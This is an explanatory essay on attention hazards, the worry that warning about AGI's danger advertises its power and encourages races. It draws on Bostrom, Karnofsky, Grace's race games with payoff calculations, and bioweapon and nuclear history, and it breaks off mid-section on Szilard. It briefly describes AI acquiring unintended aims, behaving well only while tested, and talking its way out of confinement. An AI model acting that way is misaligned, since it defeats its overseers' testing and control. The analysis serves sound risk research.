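# Attention hazards and the danger of advertising AGI's power

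## What an attention hazard is, and why the idea was applied to talk about AGI

An attention hazard is a risk of harm that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even when the idea is already public. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways true information can do damage and dates back at least to a 2009 draft. Bostrom's example of an attention hazard concerns biological weapons. People who worry about advanced AI have since applied the idea to their own warnings. They fear that telling the world how dangerous such AI could be also tells it how powerful such AI could be, and so encourages people to build it.

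Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Definitions of AGI vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes one that requires a system to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human does, and a much stricter one that requires it to match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use a definition close to the stricter one, and they picture superintelligence as perhaps as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs or fieldmice. These differences may help explain why many people expect AGI within a decade while a few hold that it has already arrived.

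The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI that can do AI research can help build a successor that is even better at it. Some writers conclude that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. A lead that large is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and others who expect spies to wipe out any lead.

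Suppose a researcher tells a defence minister who has never thought about AGI that it could escape control and overpower humanity, and that work on it should therefore slow down. The minister concludes that a machine able to overpower humanity could surely overpower a neighbouring country, and that her own side must have it first.

She heard the warning correctly, but she acted on only one of its two claims. The power claim is that AGI would be extremely powerful, and perhaps possible soon. The danger claim is that AGI could escape control and harm everyone, including its builders. The danger claim depends on the power claim, because a weak machine that escaped control would do little harm. But a listener can accept the power claim without the danger claim.

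Even a reader of Bostrom's paper could notice the claim that AI will be powerful and miss the claim that it is dangerous. In one passage he writes that AI might one day surpass biological intelligence and so become extremely powerful, but only a footnote adds that such an AI would severely threaten humanity unless rightly designed. He had, however, called AGI an existential risk three pages earlier, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Writers linked AGI to military power from early on. Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which contains an early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", grouped AGI with molecular nanotechnology as something with implications far beyond the Pentagon's plans for future war. More recently, Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which mentions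 AI's power but not its danger, although nothing in the line shows that he took the idea from a warning.

### What counts as an information hazard

Attention hazards are one kind of information hazard. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm or enables somebody to do harm. He excludes falsehoods because it is already clear how they can do harm, as when a wrong statement about a drug hurts a patient. He also excludes orders, such as a dictator's call for an invasion, because they don't cause harm by informing anyone.

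An information hazard must involve true information, so whether a warning about AGI's power counts as one depends on what AGI turns out to be like. If AGI turned out to be impossible, or ordinary in its effects, a warning that had sent billions of dollars into the field would have been an expensive mistake but not an information hazard. If AGI turned out to be powerful but easy to control, the extra builders might still arm one country against another, but they would not be hastening a disaster for everybody. The worry about advertising AGI is therefore strongest among people who think it would be both powerful and hard to control, and they are the same people who give the warnings.

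The other condition requires only a risk of harm, so nobody need have suffered yet. Convergence Analysis, a research group that wrote an explainer to clear up misuse of the term, notes that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. When someone has no specific reason to expect harm but thinks the possibility is worth keeping in mind, the group prefers "potential information hazard", and it sees little use in applying the label to all of biology. It also corrects the common misreading that information hazards harm only the people who have the information. Some do, such as a spoiled film ending, but with AGI the fear is that a listener will act on what he has learned and everyone will suffer the consequences.

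Bostrom first sorts these hazards by the form in which the information travels, and he lists six forms, which he calls modes of transfer. One is data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Another is ideas, which can be hazardous even without detailed data. A well-prepared physicist who learns that a fission reaction could make a bomb can work out the details, and even just demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will build one. The third mode is attention, which can be hazardous even when the information is already familiar. If officials talk constantly about defending against viruses, they may point an enemy towards viral weapons and away from ordinary explosives.

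The other modes have less to do with content. A template is an example that people copy, often without noticing, as they might copy a bad role model. Signaling is when communicating something reveals information about the person who does it. Bostrom's example is a subject that attracts crackpots, which able academics avoid for fear of looking like crackpots themselves, so important research isn't done. Evocation depends on how something is described, since a vivid description can trigger psychological processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

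### How attention does harm when the idea is already public

Talking about a dangerous idea can matter even when the idea is already public. Bostrom explains why from the adversary's side. There are countless ways to do harm, and a person who wants to do it has to search for the one that would work best, which takes time.

Suppose there are a thousand possible lines of attack, one of them far better than the rest, and each takes a month to examine. An adversary who examines them in random order will need about five hundred months on average, or more than forty years, to find the best one. Then the defenders publish a list of the ten threats that worry them most, and the best line of attack is on it. The search now takes five or six months on average. Every item on the list was already public, but the defenders gave away their ranking, which was the product of honest expert work. This leads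 to Bostrom's uncomfortable corollary that the better defenders become at concentrating on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

The fact that an idea is already published is therefore a poor excuse for discussing it further, because each new discussion draws more attention to it. Bostrom suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much substance it has, and a person who cannot judge the idea on its merits can still notice how many clever people are talking about it.

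Trying to conceal an idea may be worse, because an adversary who notices learns that some well-informed person thinks it worth concealing, and may put more effort into it than before. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book by Peter Wright that he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He describes the attempts that backfire as "clumsy". Someone could still avoid the problem by never raising the subject, since an adversary would then have nothing to notice.

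AI researchers could also react badly to pressure out of defiance. Seth Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) considered how to get AI developers to choose safe designs, and warned that constraints from outside the field can make matters worse. It compared this to the belief that a constitutional ban on flag burning would lead to more burned flags, because burning one would become a protest against the ban. Baum therefore gave weight to who delivers a message and how they frame it. Bostrom's adversary, by contrast, acts on the inference that a secret must be valuable. A campaigner who wants AI developers to hold back has to consider both reactions.

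### Which modes a warning about AGI involves

A warning that AGI could overpower humanity contains hardly any data, and nobody learns to write the code from it. For a listener who has never considered AGI, such as the minister, the warning is an idea hazard, because it introduces a possibility she had not thought of. It is a weaker idea hazard than the idea of the fission bomb, which gives a physicist guidance as well as a goal, whereas "build a machine cleverer than people" leaves nearly everything still to find out. But the warning does give the minister a reason to pay others to find out. On this account, the listeners to worry about include people with large budgets and no technical skill.

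Many other listeners have met the idea in films and dismissed it, and for them the warning is an attention hazard. A man who has watched a dozen films about rebellious machines learns nothing from the bare statement that machines might take over. But if a visibly frightened professor of computer science tells him so, he learns that an expert takes the idea seriously, and he starts paying attention to something he had treated as entertainment. This is a problem for anyone who wants to warn well, because the credibility that makes people listen to the claim that AGI is dangerous also makes them listen to the claim that it is powerful.

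A warning can also change as people pass it on. In a 2020 article, Convergence Analysis expected the surviving versions of an idea to be simpler, more striking, and more useful, or at least more useful-looking, than the original. In its partly invented example, an AI researcher sets out reasons to think very carefully about existential risk from AGI, and several newspapers report this. The stories that spread furthest predict extinction within twenty years, show the Terminator, and leave out the researcher's proposals for reducing the risk.

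Convergence Analysis worried that safety work would lose respect, and did not discuss a rush to build AGI. The same pressures could produce such a rush, though, because a version of the message that promises power looks more useful to an ambitious listener than a plea for care. This is conjecture, and the group itself calls many of its claims somewhat speculative and asks for evidence. The harm would also fall partly outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which does not cover messages that retelling has made false.

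### Builders who mean no harm

Bostrom's account of attention hazards involves an adversary who is looking for the best way to hurt people. Hardly anyone who wants to build AGI has that aim. Companies want to sell it, and government ministers want their countries to be safe.

Bostrom's category of development hazard fits them better. It comes from his second sorting, by type of effect, which separates it from adversarial risks, in which information strengthens an enemy or competitor. In a development hazard, progress in some field gives people new capabilities that have bad consequences, whether or not anyone is already competing. His main example is physics before the Second World War. Many physicists had entered the profession for the sheer joy of discovery and found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The category also includes medical advances that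 save infants and so add to the risk of overpopulation. Bostrom adds that a development can carry a risk and still be well worth pursuing.

He writes that risks from AI can enter his scheme in the same ways as risks from any other potentially dangerous technology. He counts a technology as a development hazard if it is likely to cause some severe accident, and an AGI's escape from its well-meaning builders would be such an accident. His catalogue also has a separate entry, "artificial intelligence hazard", for what the machine itself might do. In that entry, the threat comes from a program's cleverness more than from any physical equipment. He suggests that a superintelligence that could communicate only by text might talk its way out of confinement.

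Investors and research directors also face a vast field of possible projects and want to know which would pay off most. Someone who warns them that AGI could overpower humanity also tells them where an enormous payoff may lie, so harm can follow even if nobody involved is malicious.

Whether getting ahead looks like a defence depends on which type of hazard the listener thinks she faces. It is a recognised defence against an enemy, and Bostrom describes a military leader who accepts that discoveries will leak and stays safe by keeping a few steps ahead. But he notes that if secrets leak faster as the lead widens, or if weapons reach a point beyond which nobody can improve them, haste only brings every country to the dangerous level sooner. Getting ahead doesn't protect anyone from an accident, because the first to build the technology is also the first who can have the accident.

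A single technology can pose both types of risk, and Rendall and colleagues find both in a race to AGI. They describe two old dangers, that a rival might win and that the race might start a war. The third is that humans might lose control of AI altogether. The minister's crash programme addresses the first danger, but it worsens the third if, as Rendall and colleagues argue, striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety.

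Bostrom was also wary of his own field. He wrote that efforts to think about a risk area such as existential risk might "do more harm than good", because a person who gets a good idea will be tempted to share it, and sharing it may create a hazard. He expressed only a hope that such work reduces risk on balance, writing that "one likes to believe" it does.

Bostrom did not offer his catalogue of information hazards as a guide to action. He set aside how common and how serious these harms are, and how they compare with the benefits of information. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though no hazard existed, and he ended by describing two opposite attitudes to dangerous knowledge, one restrictive and one open, without choosing between them. Calling a warning about AGI an attention hazard therefore identifies a way it could do harm, but doesn't establish how much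 harm it does. That depends mainly on how many of the people who hear it could build or fund AGI, and whether they take in the claim that AGI is dangerous as well as the claim that it is powerful.

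## How a warning about AGI can become a reason to build it

Some people who hear that AGI is both powerful and dangerous act only on the claim that it is powerful. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, offered an explanation for this in a 2023 post on his blog, Cold Takes. In the post, he urges readers to talk about the risks of AI, but first describes how such talk can go badly.

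In his story, somebody wants a friend to care more about AI risk. She plans to argue that AI could be enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and that building it hastily could be dangerous. She starts with the power because the danger depends on it. But the power is also easier to understand, and her friend accepts that part before she has persuaded him of the danger. He decides that people or countries he likes had better build AI first, and rushes to help them.

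The friend can believe that AGI would be powerful just by imagining machines doing the work of scientists and generals, faster and in larger numbers. It is harder for him to believe that AGI would endanger its own builders, because he has to accept that a machine could acquire aims nobody meant to give it and might behave well only while people were testing it. Karnofsky thinks many people resist these ideas because they sound like science fiction.

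This step has some indirect support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and the risks to jobs and children were the strongest. But the test was about which messages could mobilise people, and someone can understand a danger without wanting to campaign about it.

Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like his story happen in several significant cases, but that he shouldn't give examples. He ran a foundation that funded AI safety work, so he was well placed to see them. But nobody else can check how many there were, or whether the people involved would have taken up AI anyway.

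He doesn't conclude that raising awareness has done more harm than good. If nobody had tried, he thinks, there might be more time before dangerous AI arrives, but the world would still be worse off, because almost nobody would know about the major risks and no community would exist to work on them. He presents this as a judgement about a hypothetical history. He recommends explaining the danger more fully, and he worries most about listeners in and around governments.

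### The competition frame and the caution frame

Karnofsky describes the friend as having chosen the competition frame over the caution frame, terms he introduced in 2021 in *How to make the best of the most important century?*. People in the competition frame mainly ask who will build powerful AI first and whether those are the right people, while people in the caution frame mainly ask whether haste will make everybody lose, either because AI escapes control or because countries fight over it.

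The two frames often lead to opposite actions. Someone thinking about competition may want to speed up a favoured laboratory or country and take a hard line with its rivals, while someone thinking about caution may want to discourage heavy investment in AI and build trust between the same rivals.

Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition, partly because he thought the danger of uncontrolled AI is abstract, whereas the danger of falling behind a frightening country is easy to feel. He also thought that people enjoy helping good guys beat bad guys, that they are too sure who the good guys are, and that speeding up AI is lucrative and exciting work. Explaining the danger of uncontrolled AI better would not remove those attractions. He took both uncontrolled AI and competition seriously himself, and was unsure which was the more useful frame.

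A listener can also grasp the whole warning and still decide to build. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, who saw the risk of losing control as a reason to race. He argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely in AI, partly because a comfortable lead would let it give up some of that lead to work on safety. Karnofsky had also noted that someone in the caution frame might favour haste now in order to go slowly later. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if the United States would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead, and if China would not start a war to stop it from getting ahead.

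*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, that the country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or probably will. A warning can supply the first two. The other two are beliefs about rivals and have to come mostly from the listener. A nurse and a defence minister could therefore understand the same warning equally well, with only the minister coming away wanting a crash programme.

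Surveys of the public give mixed evidence about whether fear of AI leads to the competition frame. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes an experiment in which all the participants, who were Americans, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an article saying that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. This article reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. An article with a similar warning and a quotation from Stephen Hawking about the good of all people made little difference, as did one urging America to stay ahead.

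So a warning can make people less keen to compete. This warning was about war, though, which everybody already understands, and it did not require readers to believe that a machine could turn on its makers. More recently, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most of the American voters it surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules for AI even if America might lose its lead.

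*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a result in the other direction, from a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Each extra point of perceived AI risk on a seven-point scale went with about 0.1 points more support for military AI, although the researchers had expected less support. The link with perceived benefits was much stronger, at 0.45 points.

They suggest that some people may think AI is too powerful for their own army to do without, or that calling AI risky may partly be a way of calling it important. Either reading would fit Karnofsky's friend. But the effect is small, and the survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show that fear caused the support. Together, these surveys give little reason to think that warnings make the general public want to race to build AGI. Karnofsky could still be right to worry about a few listeners with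 money or authority.

### Grace's three games

The friend in Karnofsky's story builds because he has missed half the argument. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked whether someone who understood the whole argument would want to race. She compared three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build.

In the arms race, each builder loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the suicide race, each builder also loses one unit, but both players lose another ten if anybody builds. In the safety-or-suicide race, if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance of the suicide race's results and a 50% chance of the arms race's results. The table shows the average result for one player, labeled "you".

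| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build alone | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| The rival builds alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player does better by building whether or not the rival does. If the rival doesn't build, the player gets 9 instead of 0, and if the rival does, the player gets −1 instead of −10. Both players therefore build and get −1, although they would each have got 0 if neither had built. In the suicide race, a player always does better by not building. If the rival is going to destroy everything, building too only lowers the player's payoff by another unit.

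In the safety-or-suicide race, each player does best by doing what the other does. If your rival doesn't build, building gets you −1 instead of 0, but if your rival builds, building gets you −6 instead of −10. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both players build and one in which neither does. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman describe a race to superintelligence in the same way and call it a trust dilemma.

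Advocates of racing usually see the situation as closer to the arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. The disagreement is mostly about the first two payoffs. If AGI is dangerous enough, racing alone is worse than nobody racing, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to start.

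### What a warning does to the choice

Grace says she chose her numbers for convenience. Varying them shows how a warning could move a listener from one game to another. The illustrative calculation below builds on her safety-or-suicide race but is not part of her essay.

Let V be the prize that a lone builder takes from the other player, D the loss that each player suffers in a disaster, c the cost of building, and p the chance of disaster if anybody builds. Suppose first that the rival will not build. A listener who builds wins V with probability 1 − p, loses D with probability p, and pays c in either case. On average he gets (1 − p)V − pD − c. Staying out gives him 0, so building alone pays if

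p < (V − c) / (V + D).

Now suppose that the rival will build. If the listener builds too, neither takes the other's prize, and he gets −pD − c. If he stays out, he faces the same chance of disaster and also loses V whenever disaster does not strike, which gives him −pD − (1 − p)V. The term −pD appears in both results and cancels. Building against a builder pays if (1 − p)V is greater than c, or

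p < 1 − c/V.

With V = 10, D = 10 and c = 1, these thresholds are 0.45 and 0.9. A listener who puts the chance of disaster below 45% builds regardless of what the rival does. Between 45% and 90% he builds only if the rival does, and Grace's 50% falls in this range. Above 90% he never builds.

The claim that AGI is powerful raises the listener's estimate of V, and the claim that it is dangerous raises his estimates of p and D. Consider four listeners who all face a cost of 1 and a possible loss of 10. The sceptic thinks AGI would be worth very little. The optimist thinks it would be valuable and fairly safe. The worrier thinks it would be just as valuable but more likely to end in disaster. The enthusiast agrees with the worrier about the likelihood of disaster but thinks AGI would be worth four times as much. The last row of the table shows the enthusiast once he is persuaded that a disaster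 would also be four times as bad. The two right-hand columns show how much better or worse off each listener expects to be if he builds AGI than if he stays out.

| Listener | V | D | p | Gain from building if the rival stays out | Gain from building if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.5 | 10 | any | −0.5 or worse | −0.5 or worse |
| Optimist | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 |
| Worrier | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | −3 | 3 |
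| Enthusiast | 40 | 10 | 0.6 | 9 | 15 |
| Enthusiast, larger disaster | 40 | 40 | 0.6 | −9 | 15 |

The sceptic never builds, because he thinks the prize wouldn't cover the cost even if AGI were perfectly safe. A campaigner could do more harm by warning him than by warning any other listener. If the warning convinces him that the prize is 10 and the chance of disaster is 30%, he becomes the optimist and builds regardless of what anyone else does. The campaigner may think the warning worked, because the sceptic now believes there is a 30% chance of catastrophe.

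More talk of danger can raise the loss the optimist fears from 10 to 40, which turns him into the worrier, who builds only if a rival does. But if the next speech also makes the prize seem four times as large, he becomes the enthusiast and will build alone again, although he is no less afraid than before. To keep a listener from starting a race, a warning that makes the prize seem larger has to make the danger seem larger too.

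The listener's choice depends heavily on how likely a disaster is, which experts disagree about. Cold Takes cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that uncontrolled AI would drastically damage the future below 5%, and others above 95%. A listener could find an expert to support almost any choice in the table. Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. At 10%, with a prize of 10 and a cost of 1, a listener would still build alone unless he thought a disaster more than eight times as bad as the prize was good. Many people would consider extinction that bad, but the 10% figure alone would not deter anyone.

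### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In the last two rows of the table, the larger disaster changes the enthusiast's gain from building alone but not his gain from building against a rival. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a more formal model around this effect. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, the first to deploy wins, and a disaster harms both equally. Because the loser suffers the disaster too, holding back protects neither player, and the size of the disaster does not affect whether leading is better than following.

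If the winner takes everything, Tan's conditions for deploying are the same as the two thresholds above. With a 60% chance of disaster and a building cost of 1, building against a rival is worthwhile for any prize above 2.5. Building alone is worthwhile only for a prize above 17.5 if the disaster would cause a loss of 10, or above 62.5 if the loss would be 40. Between the two thresholds, players build only because they expect the rival to, since building alone would bring an expected loss. Tan calls this band the "suicide region". A bigger disaster widens it by deterring players who would have built alone but not those who are sure that a rival will build.

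Real listeners are rarely that sure. Suppose the listener thinks the rival will build with probability q. Building then pays if

(1 − p)V − c > (1 − q)pD.

The left side is what he gains by not leaving the prize to the rival. The right side is the expected disaster, multiplied by the chance that his own restraint would prevent it. Fear of AGI therefore restrains him only to the extent that he thinks his restraint would help prevent the disaster. The worrier builds once he thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to build. For the enthusiast who fears the larger disaster, the threshold is only 37.5%, because he sees a bigger prize.

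A public warning could also raise q directly, since each listener knows that his rivals have heard it too. If he expects them to notice only AGI's power, he has a new reason to think they will build it, even if he understands the danger himself. What rivals know about each other's progress can also affect the race, and researchers have modelled this separately.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence its opponent through cooperation or deterrence. If so, q depends partly on what the listener does, and a crash programme would raise q.

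Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result than Tan because in their model a country can reduce the danger by pausing, even while its rival races. Each of two countries either races or pauses to maximise safety. If a racing country gets to superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance of losing control. A pausing country is less likely to get there first, but if it does, there is no disaster. The risk of disaster therefore no longer cancels out when a country compares racing with pausing.

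Their equations give a rough idea of how much a country must fear losing control of AGI before it would pause. When two evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, each prefers to pause if its rival does too, once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The threshold rises to about 8.9 times if the rival keeps racing. Someone who believes AGI could kill everyone might well accept either figure.

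But these figures are ratios, so they stay the same if a warning makes a minister think both the prize and the disaster are twice as large. Roussel and colleagues argue that expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023 show that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which brings a pause closer if nothing else changes. People who worry about advertising AGI, however, expect the perceived prize to rise too.

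Tan's assumption seems more accurate for a small country or company with a much larger rival, since the smaller one's restraint would hardly change the danger. It is less convincing for the leader of the race, whose pace may be the main reason others are hurrying. On these models, restraint could matter most when it comes from the listener most able to build AGI.

### What the model leaves out

All these calculations assume a listener who weighs costs and chances. Many people don't, which can make them too eager to build AGI, or can lead them to do nothing even if they believe the prize is enormous. Grace notices that the idea of a race sticks in people's minds even when the incentives don't support it, which would make them build too readily. She also thinks that people ignore valuable technologies more often than talk of irresistible economic forces suggests. Alexander Fleming noticed in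 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, and bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

Timing mostly strengthens the case for building too. A person who expects the profits soon and the disaster decades later may care less about the disaster. Grace mentions a similar impatience among people who hope that advanced AI will give them very long lives. They could miss out on this entirely if AI is delayed, while later generations would lose little, so they gain more if it comes early.

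Curiosity also pushes people towards building AGI. Grace describes working out how to create minds from mathematics as a deep and interesting project that can feel right to join. Someone who feels this gets part of his reward from the work itself, whether or not he wins the race, so his cost is lower and may even be negative. Suppose the sceptic in the table values the enjoyment of the work at 2. His cost of 1 becomes a net gain of 1, and he now builds alone if he puts the chance of disaster below about 14%, though he still thinks AGI is worth almost nothing. A warning that presents AGI as the most consequential invention in history might make the work more attractive to him.

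Concern for prestige can encourage people to build AGI if others admire those who build it, or discourage them if others come to think the work shameful. Grace suggests that some scientists might care more about a chance at success than about a share of the future. She also thinks stigma can spread without a treaty and restrain even people who don't share the concern behind it. Her example is human cloning, which many countries barely pursue although it might make them more competitive. A warning about AGI that creates such stigma could deter people it didn't convince.

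The model also makes building AGI look more attractive than it is, because it gives the listener only two options and leaves out working on AI safety. Grace tried a version in which each player divides effort between safety and speed. In one example, uncontrolled AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first. The player's safety work helps the rival half as much as it helps the player. The player still does best by working only on safety, because making the rival's AGI safer is worth more than a chance of winning.

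Someone who is confident in his own carefulness has a strong reason to build AGI, and this confidence can reverse the effect of a warning. The model so far has assumed that the chance of disaster is the same whoever builds. Tan also considers a player who thinks he would be safer than his rival and expects the rival to deploy AGI if he doesn't. His gain from going first then includes a "saviour premium", which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of disaster.

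The sceptic still faces a prize of 0.5, a cost of 1 and a possible loss of 10. He thinks his own AGI would have a 30% chance of causing disaster and his rival's a 60% chance. In Tan's formula, the prize and the cost together are worth −0.65 to him, but the saviour premium is 3, so he builds. If he becomes convinced that the disaster would be four times as bad, the premium rises to 12. His only reason to build AGI is to keep a more dangerous builder from getting it, so the worse he thinks a disaster would be, the more eager he is to build it. His reasoning is sound only if he is in fact more careful than his rival and building AGI first would stop the rival. His rival may believe the same things about himself, and they can't both be right about who is safer.

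## Nuclear and biological weapons: when warnings and bans drew interest

Weapons programmes offer a partial test of these models, because some of the people who started them recorded why. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give two biological cases. They write that Japan learned that Western powers thought germs useful when those powers publicly renounced germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and then developed germ weapons of its own, and that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a programme. They support each claim with only a citation, and the underlying evidence is much better for al-Qaeda than for Japan.

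### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

The Protocol is barely a page long and bans the use of poison gas and germs in war, but it does not ban research. The negotiators were thinking mainly of the gas attacks of the First World War, and they added germs because the Polish delegation asked them to, as Davison recounts in *The Role of Scientific Discovery* (2005).

For the claim about Japan, Lewis and colleagues cite a 2017 history of biological-weapons programmes by W. Seth Carus. In 1932, Shiro Ishii, a microbiologist and army surgeon, lobbied his superiors for a germ-weapons programme. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), Ishii was inspired by the Japanese delegation's own report on the Protocol. He argued that germ weapons must have significant potential, or nobody would have prohibited them. He then studied what other countries were doing and concluded that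 Japan had to start a programme or fall behind. The army agreed, and Ishii built up Unit 731, whose staff killed an estimated 3,000 prisoners at a complex near Harbin in occupied China. Japan's germ attacks caused tens to hundreds of thousands of casualties, most of them civilians.

Ishii took the ban on germ weapons as a sign that well-informed people thought they were valuable, just as Bostrom's adversary does with a secret. The sign was not very reliable, because people also ban things out of disgust or caution. The British had considered germ warfare during the First World War and judged it infeasible. But the French had set up a commission on germ weapons in 1922 and were running experiments by 1923, so at least one country that signed the ban did see a use for them.

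It is hard to say how much the Protocol mattered. Ishii was lobbying senior officers, so his arguments show what he expected to persuade them, which may not be what motivated him. He made his case seven years after Japan signed the Protocol. His other argument, that Japan would fall behind, depended only on the foreign programmes, and the French one was older than the ban. Davison also puts the point more mildly than Lewis and colleagues, writing that Japan saw the Protocol as confirming that germ weapons were useful and that this encouraged its ambitions. The Protocol may well have made Ishii's case easier to win, but none of this shows that Japan would have gone without germ weapons if the Polish delegation had said nothing.

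### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

On al-Qaeda, Lewis and colleagues cite a 2002 *New Yorker* article by Lawrence Wright about Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri. The main evidence is a message al-Zawahiri wrote on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, the head of the group's military committee. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* bought a computer from a looter in Kabul for $1,100 and found al-Qaeda's files on it, and that American officials confirmed the files were authentic.

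Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about such weapons. He told Atef that, despite their danger, al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. He and Atef started a programme the next month.

In *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2009), René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest that the enemy he meant may have been William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan too.

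The message is unusually good evidence of a cause because one of the two men who started the programme wrote it privately, a month beforehand, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate his enemies' influence on him. But it explains only why al-Qaeda turned to biological weapons. The group had already wanted weapons of mass destruction for years. It had a committee for them from the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes anthrax as probably a substitute for a nuclear bomb that al-Qaeda doubted it could get. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* also mentions frustration with the nuclear effort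 as a possible motive.

These explanations are compatible with al-Zawahiri's. Like Bostrom's adversary, al-Qaeda was already searching for a way to do harm, and American officials seem to have shortened the search.

The warnings also misled al-Qaeda. Its programme had a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, which may reflect a belief that the work would be simple. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree. Al-Qaeda had to abandon its laboratory when American-led forces entered Afghanistan in October 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and expertise, but the only anthrax it acquired was a harmless vaccine strain. The claim that germ weapons were easy to make was false, so it falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard.

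Alarm about terrorists did far more damage through people who were trying to prevent an attack. Peter Bergen describes in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) how American officials became preoccupied with the idea that terrorists might use weapons of mass destruction. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly out of a mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had such weapons and might give them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians. They also helped create al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later set off chlorine bombs. Those officials resemble the likely builders of AGI more than al-Zawahiri does, because they had power and wanted their country to be safe.

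### Szilard, Einstein and the German bomb

Fear of a rival also drove several of the early germ-weapons programmes. Davison writes that belief in extensive German work was a major reason for the French programme and later for other Allied ones, although Hitler had banned offensive research. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb, where the warning came from a man who had spent years trying to keep the idea quiet.

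Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". If a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, the reaction would multiply and might release enough energy for a bomb. Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He didn't know which element would work. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split uranium.

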